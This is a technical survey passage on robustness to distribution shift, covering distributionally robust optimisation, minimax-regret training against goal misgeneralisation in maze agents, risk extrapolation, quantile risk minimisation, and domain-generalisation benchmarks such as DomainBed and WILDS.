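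The KL ball with $r = 1.4$ is just large enough to include the test environment, but DRO still chooses colour. Raising shape's error from 25% to 100% requires a divergence of only $\ln 4$, or about 1.39, so the ball also includes distributions in which shape is always wrong. No other radius would help, because the worst-case error rate over a KL ball depends only on the rule's ordinary error and never falls as that error rises. The same is true of every f-divergence ball and of CVaR. Reweighting individual examples treats the images that shape gets wrong the same as those that colour gets wrong, even though only the colouring can change.

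DRO over a Wasserstein ball can produce a classifier that uses shape if the distance reflects which changes are likely. Suppose recolouring a digit moves it a distance of 1, and changing its shape to indicate the other label moves it a distance of 5. At $r = 0.2$, an adversary can recolour 20% of the images or change the shape of 4%, so the largest error is 35% for a classifier that uses colour and 29% for one that uses shape. But if the developer measures distance pixel by pixel, turning a 4 into a 9 may be a smaller change than recolouring it, and DRO would again produce a classifier that uses colour.

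The last row of the table shows that Group DRO can also solve the problem if the images are grouped by label and colour, much as Waterbirds are grouped by label and background. Mixtures of the four groups include every rate of agreement between colour and label, from 0% to 100%, so the test environment is one of them. A classifier that relies on colour gets every red image with label 0 wrong, whereas one that relies on shape gets 25% of each group wrong. The images are the same as before, but the developer has to suspect colour to define these groups.

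Group DRO thus protects against changes in the proportions of groups in the training data. It cannot protect a difficult group that is absent from training, as Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence*. Zhao adds that coarse groups can hide failures and that small groups give noisy estimates of risk. Li and Zhang prove a related result for families of problems in which an unstable feature's correlation with the label can reverse outside training. In the hardest of these problems, both ERM and worst-group training have a higher worst-case risk than Li and Zhang's invariance method, and the gap grows with the strength of the unstable correlations. The result assumes that the training environments vary enough to reveal which features are unstable.

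Training for the worst case can still protect against environments outside the set as a side effect. If colour agreed with the label in 70% of images in a third training environment, colour's largest error would be 30%, and Group DRO would switch to shape. The resulting predictor would also withstand the reversal, even though no mixture of the three environments contains one. Some methods try to produce this effect deliberately by allowing weights that a mixture cannot have, including negative ones.

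### Sets that are too large or too small

A common objection to DRO is that large uncertainty sets make predictors too conservative, while small ones have little effect. Sagawa and colleagues agree with both points when the set is a divergence ball. They say that large balls can make training focus on implausible distributions. In Colored MNIST, an example is a distribution in which the digit's shape always indicates the wrong label.

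At the other extreme, theorists often study balls with a radius of about $1/n$ for $n$ training examples. At that size, DRO acts as regularisation. For 50,000 training images coloured as in Colored MNIST, predicting from colour has an error of 15% on the training data and about 15.2% on the worst distribution in a KL ball of that size. The increase is about 1.4 standard errors, so the ball covers little more than the sampling noise in the training set.

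One reply is that the set of distributions used in training can include large shifts of a few kinds and only small shifts of every other kind. Group DRO allows any change in the proportions of the groups but none in the examples within each group. In the tuned experiments, it lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points and raised worst-group accuracy by 11 to 41 points. A developer who expects the rare groups to stay rare may still prefer ERM.

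This reply works when the developer knows roughly which proportions may change. The lipstick experiment suggests approximate knowledge can be enough. But the developer has no basis for choosing groups or a Wasserstein distance for a change nobody has thought of.

Caution has a second cause, which a better choice of groups does not remove. Some environments are hard for every predictor. Suppose the best possible error is 5% at one hospital and 40% at another, where the scans are blurred:

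| Predictor | Error, clear scans | Error, blurred scans | Largest error | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35% | 40% | 40% | 30 points |
| B | 6% | 41% | 41% | 1 point |

Regret is the gap between a predictor's error and the best possible error in the same environment. Only the blurred scans affect the largest error, so minimising it selects A, which is needlessly bad on clear scans. Minimising the largest regret selects B. But minimising regret doesn't solve the problem of missing environments. In Colored MNIST, colour is the better rule in both training environments and has zero regret in each, so minimising the largest regret would select it too.

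### Minimax regret in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by giving it rewards for what it does. Designers often train the policy in a simulator that can generate many different levels, such as mazes with different layouts. The return $V(\pi; \theta)$ is the total reward that policy $\pi$ can expect in level $\theta$, with later rewards counting slightly less. Its regret is

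$$G(\pi; \theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi'; \theta) - V(\pi; \theta)$$

In minimax regret training, a program called the adversary looks for levels where the current policy has high regret, and the policy then trains on them.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) applies this method to goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays competent in a new environment but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. In the paper's simplest task, a mouse must find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner, so going to the corner earns almost as much reward as going to the cheese.

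An adversary that looked for low return instead of high regret mostly chose mazes in which walls cut the mouse off from the cheese. For most training mixes, about 80% of the mazes it collected were blocked in this way, compared with about 18% of ordinary mazes with the cheese in the corner. Every policy earns zero in a blocked maze, so the mouse could learn nothing from them, and it failed even in ordinary mazes. An adversary that maximises regret gains nothing by choosing an unsolvable maze, because its regret is zero.

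Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove one theorem about average return and one about regret. Both concern distinguishing levels, where a policy optimal for the wrong goal can fall short of the best return by more than some amount $C$. Both allow for imperfect training, which finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum.

The first theorem applies when returns lie between 0 and 1 and distinguishing levels make up at most $\varepsilon$ of training. Some policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return then pursues the wrong goal wherever the two goals differ. If $\varepsilon$ and the share of distinguishing levels are both 1%, such a policy loses at most 0.01 of average return in training. If $C$ is 0.9 and every deployment level is distinguishing, it loses more than 0.9 in deployment. The theorem shows that training on average return permits this policy, not that training will find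 it.

The second theorem states that any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax regret optimum is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best return under every distribution over the levels. The policy can see the whole level, so a single policy could act optimally in each one, which makes the lowest possible maximum regret zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that optimum therefore has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in every level, and so at most $\varepsilon$ on average under any deployment distribution.

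An image classifier usually can't see which environment an image comes from, so it has no such guarantee. Suppose $\mathcal{U}$ included the test environment of Colored MNIST. The best rule in the second training environment follows colour, the best rule in the test environment predicts the opposite, and each has 10% error in its own environment. A rule based on shape has 25% error in both, so its regret is 15 points. No fixed rule has a lower maximum regret, because none averages below 25% error across the two environments. Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend their theorem to agents that can't see the whole level by adding a term for regret that no policy can avoid.

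### How well the regret methods worked

The experiments used three tasks in 13-by-13 mazes. The first was the cheese-in-the-corner task. In the second, the cheese usually lay on a dish, and the wrong goal was to reach the dish. In the third, the mouse collected keys and used them to open chests. Most training levels had few keys and many chests, while the test levels had many keys and few chests, so a mouse that valued keys for their own sake wasted time collecting them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, and also tried 0% and 100% for comparison. They tested the policies on levels that were nearly all distinguishing.

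The study compared domain randomisation, which draws levels at fixed frequencies, with two adversaries. Robust prioritised level replay keeps the levels with the highest estimated regret and trains on them again. ACCEL also makes small edits to those levels to create new ones. In the main experiments, its edits could move walls but not the cheese, so they could make more rare levels from existing rare ones but could not turn common levels into rare ones.

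Agents trained with domain randomisation pursued the wrong goal until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of training in the corner and key tasks, and about 1% in the dish task. All the regret methods succeeded at 1% in the corner task. When ACCEL had the exact best return for each level, it succeeded in all three tasks at every positive share tested, down to one level in 100,000. The regret methods took about twice as long to run, but even after 1.5 billion steps in the dish task, domain randomisation gave less protection at the lowest shares than most regret methods gave after 200 million.

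Computing exact regret requires a program that can solve every level, which is rarely available outside small mazes. The practical alternative estimates regret by comparing the policy's current return with the best return it has ever achieved in that level. In the key task, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than domain randomisation. The distinguishing levels had few chests, so the mouse rarely earned a high return by chance. The estimate therefore understated the best possible return, and the adversary passed over those levels.

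In the main experiments, when training contained no distinguishing levels, the adversaries had none to select and the policies pursued the wrong goal. In a separate experiment, Abdel Sadek and colleagues let ACCEL's edits move the cheese anywhere, and ACCEL succeeded even without distinguishing levels in the original distribution. By allowing that edit, the developers had in effect enlarged $\mathcal{U}$. This is easier in a simulator than with recorded data, since a hospital can't collect data on patients with a disease that doesn't exist yet.

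Another experiment tested the policies with the cheese placed anywhere, although the rare training levels had placed it only within a limited area around the corner. Domain randomisation failed for every size of that area, while the regret methods succeeded in some cases. The second theorem doesn't cover this result, because the adversary could not choose the test levels.

Minimax regret also requires a correct reward in the rare levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume this, but they note that designers may specify the reward wrongly there. An adversary that selects high-regret levels would then train the policy on the designers' mistakes.

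## Can a model be trained to extrapolate beyond its training environments?

Group DRO protects against mixtures of the training environments, but a new environment can fall outside the range of those mixtures. For example, the scanners in the training data may differ slightly in contrast, while a future hospital's scanner has far lower contrast than any of them. Extrapolation objectives assume that future shifts go in the same directions as the differences between training environments but may be much larger.

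### From mixtures to negative weights

The weights in a mixture are zero or positive and add up to 1, so colour is wrong in 10% to 20% of images in every mixture of Colored MNIST's training environments. If the weights can be negative but still add up to 1, the rate can leave this range. Weights of 2 on the first environment and −1 on the second give 2 × 20% − 10% = 30%. Weights of 8 and −7 give 90%, which exactly matches the reversed test environment because shape is equally reliable in every environment.

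Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020) built a training objective on this idea in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*. The min–max form of risk extrapolation (REx) uses the worst weighted sum of the risks in $m$ training environments:

$$\min_f \max_{\substack{\sum_e \lambda_e = 1 \\ \lambda_e \ge \lambda_{\min}}} \sum_{e=1}^m \lambda_e R^e(f) = \min_f \left[(1 - m\lambda_{\min}) \max_e R^e(f) + \lambda_{\min} \sum_{e=1}^m R^e(f)\right]$$

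With $\lambda_{\min} = 0$, this is Group DRO. As $\lambda_{\min}$ becomes more negative, the objective penalizes differences between the risks more heavily, and in the limit it allows only predictors with equal risks in all training environments.

Some of these weighted sums don't correspond to any real environment. In Colored MNIST, for example, weights of −2 and 3 would make colour wrong in −10% of images. Krueger and colleagues accept such cases as a by-product of the method.

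Their other form replaces the maximum with a penalty on the variance of the risks. Written with the mean risk, it is

$$\min_f \left[\frac{1}{m}\sum_{e=1}^m R^e(f) + \beta\, \text{Var}\left(R^1(f), \dots, R^m(f)\right)\right]$$

They add the penalty to the sum of the risks instead. With two environments, this doubles the $\beta$ needed for the same effect. They find the variance form simpler, more stable and more effective than the min–max form.

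### Both forms on Colored MNIST

The table uses the error rate as the risk. The third rule predicts 1 only when colour and shape both indicate 1.

| Rule | Errors in the two training environments | Min–max objective | Variance objective | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 20%, 10% | $0.20 - 0.10\lambda_{\min}$ | $0.15 + 0.0025\beta$ | 90% |
| Shape | 25%, 25% | $0.25$ | $0.25$ | 25% |
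| Both must indicate 1 | 22.5%, 17.5% | $0.225 - 0.05\lambda_{\min}$ | $0.20 + 0.000625\beta$ | 57.5% |

In the min–max form, the predictor switches from colour to shape once $\lambda_{\min}$ falls below −0.5. At that value, colour is wrong in 25% of images in the worst weighted sum, as often as shape. The switch happens even though this is far below the 90% in the test environment.

In the variance form, the shape rule has a lower objective than the colour rule once $\beta$ exceeds 40, but the rule that needs both cues has the lowest objective when $\beta$ is between about 27 and 80. The shape rule is therefore best only above 80. The variance falls with the square of the difference between the risks, so a predictor that still depends partly on colour receives a small penalty. The min–max form has no intermediate stage, because all three rules tie at −0.5.

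### Choosing how far to extrapolate

With two environments, a $\lambda_{\min}$ of −1 extends the range on each side by the full distance between the environments, and −7 extends it by seven times that distance. To choose a value, a developer would need to know how many times larger the deployment shift might be than the shift seen in training. The value at which the predictor switches also depends on the accuracy of a stable rule that the developer has not yet found. If colour were wrong in 16% and 14% of the training images, instead of 20% and 10%, shape would beat colour only for $\beta$ above 1,000 or $\lambda_{\min}$ below −4.5.

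Held-out data from the training environments can't settle the choice, because colour is the more accurate rule there. Krueger and colleagues used Arjovsky and colleagues' settings for Colored MNIST and reached 68.7% test accuracy with the variance form and 66.1% with the min–max form. Group DRO reached 22.3%. They note that some of the reported results came from tuning on the test set. When they chose settings using only training environments, on a version of the problem that averages over different test environments, the variance form scored 52.1% and ERM 52.0%. On three collections of photographs and other images, the variance form's accuracy was within 0.8 percentage points of ERM's.

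The timing of the penalty also affects the results. If the penalty is strong from the start, the network can satisfy it by making the same prediction for every image, since its risk is then the same in every environment. If the penalty comes too late, the network has already memorised the training images, and its loss is close to zero in every environment. Krueger and colleagues got the best results on Colored MNIST by raising the penalty after about 100 passes through the data. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022) found a similar effect in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, where the variance form reached 55.2% from a random start and 71.6% when the network was first trained with ERM.

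REx outperformed IRM when Krueger and colleagues also varied the mix of digits, classes or shades between the training environments. Unlike IRM, REx rewards a model for performing equally well on different kinds of input even when the correct prediction for each input is the same in every environment. At strong levels of this extra shift, none of 340 random combinations of settings brought IRM above chance. REx beat chance with 4.4% of the combinations when the classes varied, 23.7% when the digits varied and 2.0% when the shades varied. A developer without test data would still have trouble finding a combination that works.

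In another experiment, Krueger and colleagues trained simulated robots whose observations included misleading copies of part of the robot's state. The copies were scaled by 1 or 2 in training and by 3 at test. REx outperformed ERM and IRM on both tasks, which supports using REx when the new shift continues a change seen in training.

### What equal risks can identify

Krueger and colleagues prove that REx can recover the causes of a label under strict conditions. They assume linear relations and squared error, data that include all the causes, environments that do not change how those causes produce the label, and examples that are all equally hard to label. They also require three training environments for each input variable, each fixing that variable at a different value.

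To see why three are needed, suppose a predictor's weight on one input is wrong by $a$. If that input is fixed at $x$, the squared error is a quadratic function of $x$ with leading term $a^2x^2$. A quadratic takes the same value at most twice, so the risk can be equal at three different values of $x$ only if $a = 0$. The proof repeats this argument, starting with the last effects and working back to the causes. Twenty inputs would need 60 such environments, far more than most datasets have. Eastwood and colleagues weaken the requirement on interventions, but they still assume that the causal predictor has the same risk in every environment.

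### Equal risks without stable features

The main objection to REx follows from that last assumption. If the label is noisier in one environment than in another, a correct causal predictor has different risks in the two environments, while a predictor based on an unstable feature may have the same risk in both.

Krueger and colleagues acknowledge the problem and analyse it with a variant of the earlier regression problem:

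$$X_1 \leftarrow N(0, 1), \qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + N(0, \sigma^2), \qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + N(0, 1)$$

Suppose the variance $\sigma^2$ of the label noise is 1 in one training environment and 3 in the other. In a new environment, $\sigma^2$ is 1 again, but a faulty sensor raises the noise variance of $X_2$ to 25.

| Predictor | Squared error, $\sigma^2 = 1$ | Squared error, $\sigma^2 = 3$ | Squared error with faulty sensor |
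|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, $\tfrac{1}{3}X_1 + \tfrac{2}{3}X_2$ | 0.56 | 0.78 | 11.2 |
| Cause only, $X_1$ | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Effect only, $X_2$ | 1 | 1 | 25 |

Among linear predictors with equal risks in the two training environments, $X_2$ alone has the lowest risk, so strong REx selects it. In the new environment, this predictor has a higher risk than ERM's and 25 times the risk of the causal predictor. $X_2$ would violate IRM's full constraint, because the best weight on it is 2/3 in the first environment and 4/5 in the second, while the best weight on $X_1$ is 1 in both. In experiments of this type, Krueger and colleagues found that IRM succeeded and REx performed poorly.

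One repair that has been tried is to estimate each environment's difficulty by the variance of the label and subtract that baseline from its risk. This would work in the example, where the baselines are 2 and 4 and the causal predictor's adjusted risk is −1 in both environments. But the variance of the label also changes when $X_1$ becomes more spread out, even though the causal predictor's error stays the same. This may be why the correction hurt results in experiments where the label noise did not vary.

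Krueger and colleagues reply that it isn't overly restrictive to assume that the label's mechanism stays fixed. But label noise can easily differ in practice. One hospital may confirm diagnoses with a biopsy while another relies on a single doctor's reading. Risks can also differ because the patients differ, even if the mechanism is the same. In the earlier smoking example, a predictor that gives the correct probabilities of disease (20% for smokers and 5% for non-smokers) has a squared error of 0.104 at one hospital and 0.070 at the other. REx would penalise it for the difference.

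### Aiming at a chosen share of environments

Eastwood and colleagues replace the penalty weight with a number that is easier to interpret. Their method, quantile risk minimisation, relies on the earlier assumption of random draws from one source $Q$. The developer chooses a share $\alpha$, such as 90%, and training looks for the predictor with the lowest risk level $t$ that holds in at least that share of environments:

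$$\min_{f,\,t} \; t \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr_{e \sim Q}\left[R^e(f) \le t\right] \ge \alpha$$

Dwork and colleagues, by contrast, fix the acceptable error and limit the share of environments that exceed it.

The learner has only a few training risks from which to estimate this level. Simply using their observed distribution would imply that no future risk can exceed the largest one seen in training. Eastwood and colleagues therefore fit a smooth distribution whose upper tail extends further. If the fitted distribution is normal, the objective becomes

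$$\min_f \left[\bar{R}(f) + z_\alpha\, s(f)\right]$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the mean training risk, $s$ is the sample standard deviation of the training risks, and $z_\alpha$ is 1.28 for $\alpha = 90\%$ and 1.64 for 95%. In Colored MNIST, colour has a mean error of 15% and a standard deviation of 7.1 percentage points. Its estimated level is 24.1% at $\alpha = 90\%$ and 26.6% at 95%, compared with shape's 25% at both. Shape wins once $\alpha$ exceeds about 92%.

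That 92% is not a forecast, because the test environment is practically impossible under the fitted distribution. Colour's error rate there is 90%, more than ten standard deviations above the mean. The method withstands the reversal because it no longer uses colour, even though it greatly underestimated how badly colour could fail.

Eastwood and colleagues prove that the estimated level approaches the true one as the number of environments and the number of examples in each grow. With only two environments, there is a 90% chance that a given predictor's risk is below the true 95% level in both, so the estimate depends heavily on the assumed shape of the tail. The bound from Li and colleagues described earlier doesn't assume a shape, but it uses 4.36 standard deviations for 95% instead of 1.64. They also warn that a low variance over the training environments doesn't guarantee a low variance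 over the whole source. This applies equally to REx.

The method did better than ERM on iWildCam, a collection of animal photographs from 243 training cameras and 48 other test cameras. With $\alpha = 90\%$, the risk at the 90th percentile of test cameras fell from 2.73 under ERM to 1.81, and the average fell from 1.31 to 0.98. Eastwood and colleagues caution that the test cameras may not be a representative sample. On a dataset of molecules with 44,930 training environments, ERM had the lowest average risk, 0.051, but its worst test risk was 16.0. With $\alpha = 99\%$, the average rose to 0.053 and the worst risk fell to 7.2.

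As $\alpha$ approaches 100%, the method also prioritises equal risks over everything else, and would select only $X_2$ in the example with unequal label noise.

### Extrapolating to new inputs

A new environment may also contain inputs outside the training range while the relation between input and label stays the same. *Engression* (Shen and Meinshausen, 2023) addresses this problem in regression by fitting a neural network to the full conditional distribution of the label, $p(y \mid x)$, instead of only its average. The fitted network can then generate possible labels for a given input.

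Their main assumption is that noise enters before the nonlinear relation:

$$Y = g(X + \eta)$$

where $\eta$ is the noise. Suppose the recorded dose $X$ of a drug runs from 0 to 10, while the dose a patient actually absorbs is up to 2 units higher or lower. Let the response be the square of the absorbed dose. Patients with a recorded dose of 10 then have responses from 64 to 144, and the highest response comes from a patient who absorbed 12. The data therefore contain information about an absorbed dose of 12, though no recorded dose exceeded 10.

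A learner can use this information without observing the absorbed doses. If $g$ is increasing and the noise has the same distribution at every dose, the curve of the highest responses is the curve of the median responses shifted two units to the left. The learner can estimate the shift from the part of the range where both curves are visible, then use it to extend the median curve. If the median of the noise is zero, the median response to a recorded dose of 12 is 144. These data do not determine the median response to doses above 12.

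Shen and Meinshausen prove that their method can extrapolate under assumptions of this kind, including that $g$ is monotonic, and that least-squares and quantile regression fall short under the same assumptions. Least squares fits only the average at each dose, which discards the link between the curves, and quantile regression fits each curve separately, which does not enforce the link. They report that their noise model suits many real datasets. If the noise instead came from the instrument that measures the response, so that $Y = g(X) + \eta$, the spread at a dose of 10 would carry no information about higher doses.

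### Unseen combinations and future dates

Li and colleagues argue that a method claiming to improve on ERM must either learn at a faster rate or show that its models can extrapolate without further data. The second option requires assumptions about the form of the relation or the shift. For nonlinear models, one useful assumption is that each input makes a separate contribution to the prediction:

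$$f(x_1, x_2) = f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2)$$

Suppose younger non-smokers stay in hospital for 5 days on average, older non-smokers for 12 and younger smokers for 9. The formula implies 12 + 9 − 5 = 16 days for older smokers, even if the training data include none. The functions $f_1$ and $f_2$ can have any shape, but age and smoking must vary separately in training. If every older patient smoked, the learner could not separate the effects of age and smoking. And if the effects multiply instead of adding, the correct average for older smokers is 12 × 9 / 5 = 21.6 days.

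Extrapolation also amplifies sampling error. With 1,000 images from each training environment of Colored MNIST, the estimated error of the colour rule on an equal mixture has a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points. With the weights of 8 and −7 that reproduce the test environment, the standard error is about 12 points. *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization* leaves this error out of its statistical comparison because, as Li and colleagues note, the comparison assumes unlimited data from each environment.

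Some environments can be ordered by date or another number, such as temperature or camera angle. Continuous and temporal domain generalisation methods use this order to learn how the relation between inputs and labels changes, then project the change forward. Eastwood and colleagues suggest using time as one way to move beyond the assumption that environments are independent.

The projection depends on the assumed form of the trend. Suppose colour was wrong in 10% of images last year and 20% this year. If the error rate keeps rising by the same amount, it will be 30% next year and 40% the year after. If instead the log-odds that colour is right keep falling by the same amount, the rates will be 36% and 56%. Both trends fit the two observed years exactly, but after two more years red points to label 1 only under the first trend. More years of data would help to choose between them if the change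 stays gradual. A sudden change, such as the arrival of COVID-19 patients at the Toronto hospitals in 2020, need not follow any trend in the earlier records.

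## How is robustness to unseen environments measured?

Researchers can't test a model in an environment that doesn't exist yet, so they hold out an environment they already have and treat it as unseen. A good score is evidence of robustness only if no information about the held-out environment influenced the model and that environment differs from the others in a way that would hurt a model relying on unstable features.

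### Holding out one environment

The standard procedure, for a dataset such as PACS with its photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, is:

1. Hide one environment, such as the sketches.
2. Train on the other three.
3. Measure accuracy on the hidden one.
4. Repeat with each of the other environments hidden, and average the four results.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used empirical risk minimization (ERM) to train models on three image styles and tested them on a fourth. Accuracy was 97.8% when the unseen style was photographs, 88.1% for paintings, 79.1% for sketches and 78.0% for cartoons, an average of 85.7%.

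Each of these figures comes from a different network, so their average measures the training method's performance rather than that of a single deployable model. The four figures also aren't independent, because any two networks share two of their three training environments.

### Choosing hyperparameters

Hyperparameters are settings that a developer fixes before training, such as the size of each training step or the weight of an invariance penalty. Developers usually try several settings and keep the one with the best accuracy on validation data, which are labelled examples left out of training. In domain generalisation there should be no such data from the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compare three ways of choosing:

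- Training-environment validation: keep back part of each training environment, pool these parts, and choose the setting that does best on them. This assumes that the test environment resembles the training environments.
- Leave-one-environment-out: for each setting, train several networks, each without one of the training environments, and average their accuracy on the environments they missed. Then retrain on all the training environments with the best setting. This assumes that all the environments come from one source.
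- Test-environment validation, also called oracle selection: choose the setting that does best on labelled data from the test environment.

Test-environment validation, or oracle selection, chooses a method's settings using labels from the environment that is supposed to be unseen. A developer who had those labels could train on them. Oracle selection also favors methods whose results vary more. If a method's accuracy in the test environment varies between settings with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the best of 20 settings will be about 3.7 points above the average from this variation alone, and a developer without test labels would not know which setting it was. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider oracle selection a valid way to benchmark, but they report it for comparison, limited to 20 settings per method and without early stopping.

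The choice matters most on Colored MNIST. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's version hides each of three environments in turn, and colour agrees with the label in 90%, 80% and 10% of their images. When the 10% environment is hidden, networks that follow colour score best on validation data from the other two, but they are right on only 10% of test images. When either of the others is hidden, colour agrees with the label in only about half of the training data, so ERM uses shape and can reach 75%. The average of 75%, 75% and 10% is 53.3%, close to the 52.0% that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz measured for ERM.

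Leave-one-environment-out does worse here, at 34.2%. A likely reason is that it selects settings that train badly when the reversed environment is one of only two training environments. Each network in the selection step then trains on one environment and is tested on the other, where the relation between colour and label is reversed. Networks that follow colour therefore score below the 50% that a network would get if it had learned nothing. If this happened in two of the three cases, the average would be about 37%.

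### DomainBed

Before 2020, researchers tested new methods with different networks, datasets and ways of choosing hyperparameters, so their published scores were hard to compare. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a shared codebase, to run every method under the same conditions. Their first release covered seven image datasets and nine methods, including ERM, IRM, Group DRO and several that align feature distributions. They tried 20 random hyperparameter settings for each method and test environment, repeated the study three times, and trained 45,900 networks in total.

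| How settings were chosen | ERM, average of seven datasets | Best other method, average | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-environment validation | 67.0% | 67.2% (CORAL) | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Leave-one-environment-out | 63.8% | 64.7% (MMD) | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Test-environment validation | 68.9% | 69.4% (MMD) | 58.5% | 70.2% |

CORAL and MMD both align feature distributions between the training environments. No method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any of the three procedures. ERM also outperformed the best earlier results that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had found on four datasets. On Office-Home, a collection of pictures of everyday objects, it scored 67.5%, compared with 65.5% for the best earlier result. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that a larger network, data augmentation and careful tuning explain this, and note that other methods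 might gain from the same improvements.

The averages also depend heavily on Colored MNIST, an artificial dataset. IRM averaged slightly higher than ERM, at 69.2%, only under test-environment validation, where the researchers could use test labels to choose its settings. Without Colored MNIST, IRM averages 69.0% and ERM 70.7%, so IRM's advantage came entirely from that dataset.

Since DomainBed, a gain over a weakly tuned version of ERM is no longer strong evidence for a new method. But its results are limited to seven datasets and the networks of 2020. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves doubted whether some of these datasets were realistic, observing that someone who needs to classify cartoons would find it easiest to collect a few labelled cartoons.

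### Later changes to the protocol

A researcher can follow DomainBed's rules and still let information about the test environment influence the settings. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* that someone who has seen earlier test results can narrow the range of settings before the search begins. The usual protocol also allows different settings for each test environment, but a deployed model has to use the same settings in all of them.

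They therefore recommend testing each trained model in several unseen environments. A single setting can't fit the peculiarities of every environment, so using test labels to choose it helps less. To measure this effect, they compared validation on test environments with validation on training data, and varied how many test environments shared a setting. On three environments of NICO++, an image collection described below, validating on test environments gave an unfair advantage of 1.26 percentage points when each environment had its own setting, and 0.72 points when all three shared one. On three other environments, the advantage fell from 0.49 to 0.10 points.

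The choice of environments can matter more than the choice of settings. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) extends Colored MNIST in two ways, each adding a different fourth environment. Worst-environment accuracy stayed far below the median when colour agreed with the label 70% of the time in the added environment, but the gap nearly closed when colour agreed 20% of the time.

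This happens because ERM follows whichever feature matches the label more often in the pooled training data. When the reversed environment is held out, colour matches the label in 80% of images from the other three environments in the first extension and 63% in the second. Shape matches it in 75%, so ERM follows colour in the first and shape in the second. One added environment can therefore make the same training method look fragile or robust.

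### Splitting the error into parts

A low score doesn't show why a model failed. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2022) proposes dividing the error into components. In general, the features may lack the information needed in the new environment, or the final classifier may misuse information that the features do contain.

To separate error caused by the features from error caused by the classifier, a researcher can freeze the features and retrain only the final classifier with labels from the test environment. For example, a network that extracts both colour and shape from Colored MNIST but predicts from colour has an error of 90% in the reversed environment. A new classifier on the same features would reverse the colour rule and have an error of 10%, so 80 percentage points of the error come from the original classifier. The retrained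 classifier would be useless in the other environments, so it is only a diagnostic tool.

Galstyan and colleagues also measure invariance with a probe like the one Nguyen and colleagues used, recording how far its accuracy at identifying the environment exceeds chance. They include the test environments, since features can look the same across the training environments and still differ in a new one. They also measure invariance separately within each class, and prove that when classes are equally common, the difference within classes is at least as large as the overall difference.

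Colour in Colored MNIST shows why the second step is needed. Its overall distribution is the same in every environment, but among images with label 1, 90% are red in the second training environment and 10% are red in the reversed one. A classifier given both colour and label can therefore tell these two environments apart with 90% accuracy, 40 percentage points above chance.

### Benchmarks of natural shifts

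Rotated or recoloured digits are convenient because the researcher knows exactly what changed, but real environments differ in many ways at once. *WILDS* (2021) collects datasets in which the shifts arose in practice. Some of them test domain generalisation:

- identifying animals at new camera locations,
- finding tumours in tissue images from new hospitals,
- predicting the properties of molecules with new structures, and
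- detecting wheat heads in new parts of the world.

Another dataset contains microscope images of cells, and the task is to predict which genetic treatment the cells received. Conditions differ slightly each time a laboratory runs the experiment. According to the WILDS project, a model has to separate the biological signal from these differences to work on images from a new run.

Other WILDS datasets test subpopulation shift, the kind Group DRO addresses, where the test groups also appear in training but in different proportions. The score is often the accuracy in the worst group, because an average weighted towards easier groups would hide poor accuracy there. For example, a classifier of land use in satellite images was right 55.3% of the time in one region and 32.8% in another, so the reported result is 32.8%.

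NICO++ is a newer collection of 88,866 photographs in 60 classes. Its six public environments are contexts in which the objects appear: autumn, rock, dim light, grass, outdoors and water. Yu and colleagues used it partly because it is large enough to train a network from scratch, which isn't practical with PACS.

Natural shifts also vary in kind. *OoD-Bench* (2022) divides benchmarks into two groups. In some, the new environment mainly contains features absent from training, such as the pencil strokes of a sketch. In others, the same features are present but relate differently to the label, as colour does in Colored MNIST. Methods that did well in one group had limitations in the other. An average over both groups can therefore hide the fact that a method helps with only one kind of shift.

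### Accuracy on the line and effective robustness

Many benchmarks have a regularity that makes it harder to credit a method with robustness. If researchers train many models on the same data and plot each one's out-of-distribution accuracy against its in-distribution accuracy, the points often lie close to a rising line. This is called accuracy on the line. Researchers usually transform both accuracies first with $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the normal distribution function, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The line is then

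$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{out}}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{in}}) + b$$

Effective robustness is how far a model's out-of-distribution accuracy exceeds the value on this line. Suppose standard models with in-distribution accuracies of 80% and 90% have out-of-distribution accuracies of 60% and 75.6%. The line through these points has $a = 1$ and $b = -0.59$.

| New model | In-distribution accuracy | Out-of-distribution accuracy expected from the line | Measured | Effective robustness |
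|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 75.6% | 80.0% | 4.4 points |
| B | 95% | 85.5% | 85.5% | 0 |

Model B is still the better choice in the new environment. Effective robustness measures whether a method helps in new environments beyond making the model better in general, so a developer choosing a model to deploy should look at accuracy instead.

According to *Data Curation Matters* (2025), researchers usually judge the quality of the fit by $R^2$, the share of the variation that the line accounts for. The paper replaces accuracy with a score that gives every class equal weight, because accuracy can miss failures on rare classes.

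### Agreement on the line

A developer who has only unlabelled inputs from a new environment can't measure accuracy there, but can count how often two models make the same prediction. In many cases where plotting models' accuracy in the new environment against their accuracy in the original one gives a line, plotting the rate of agreement between pairs of models in the same way gives nearly the same line. This pattern is called agreement on the line.

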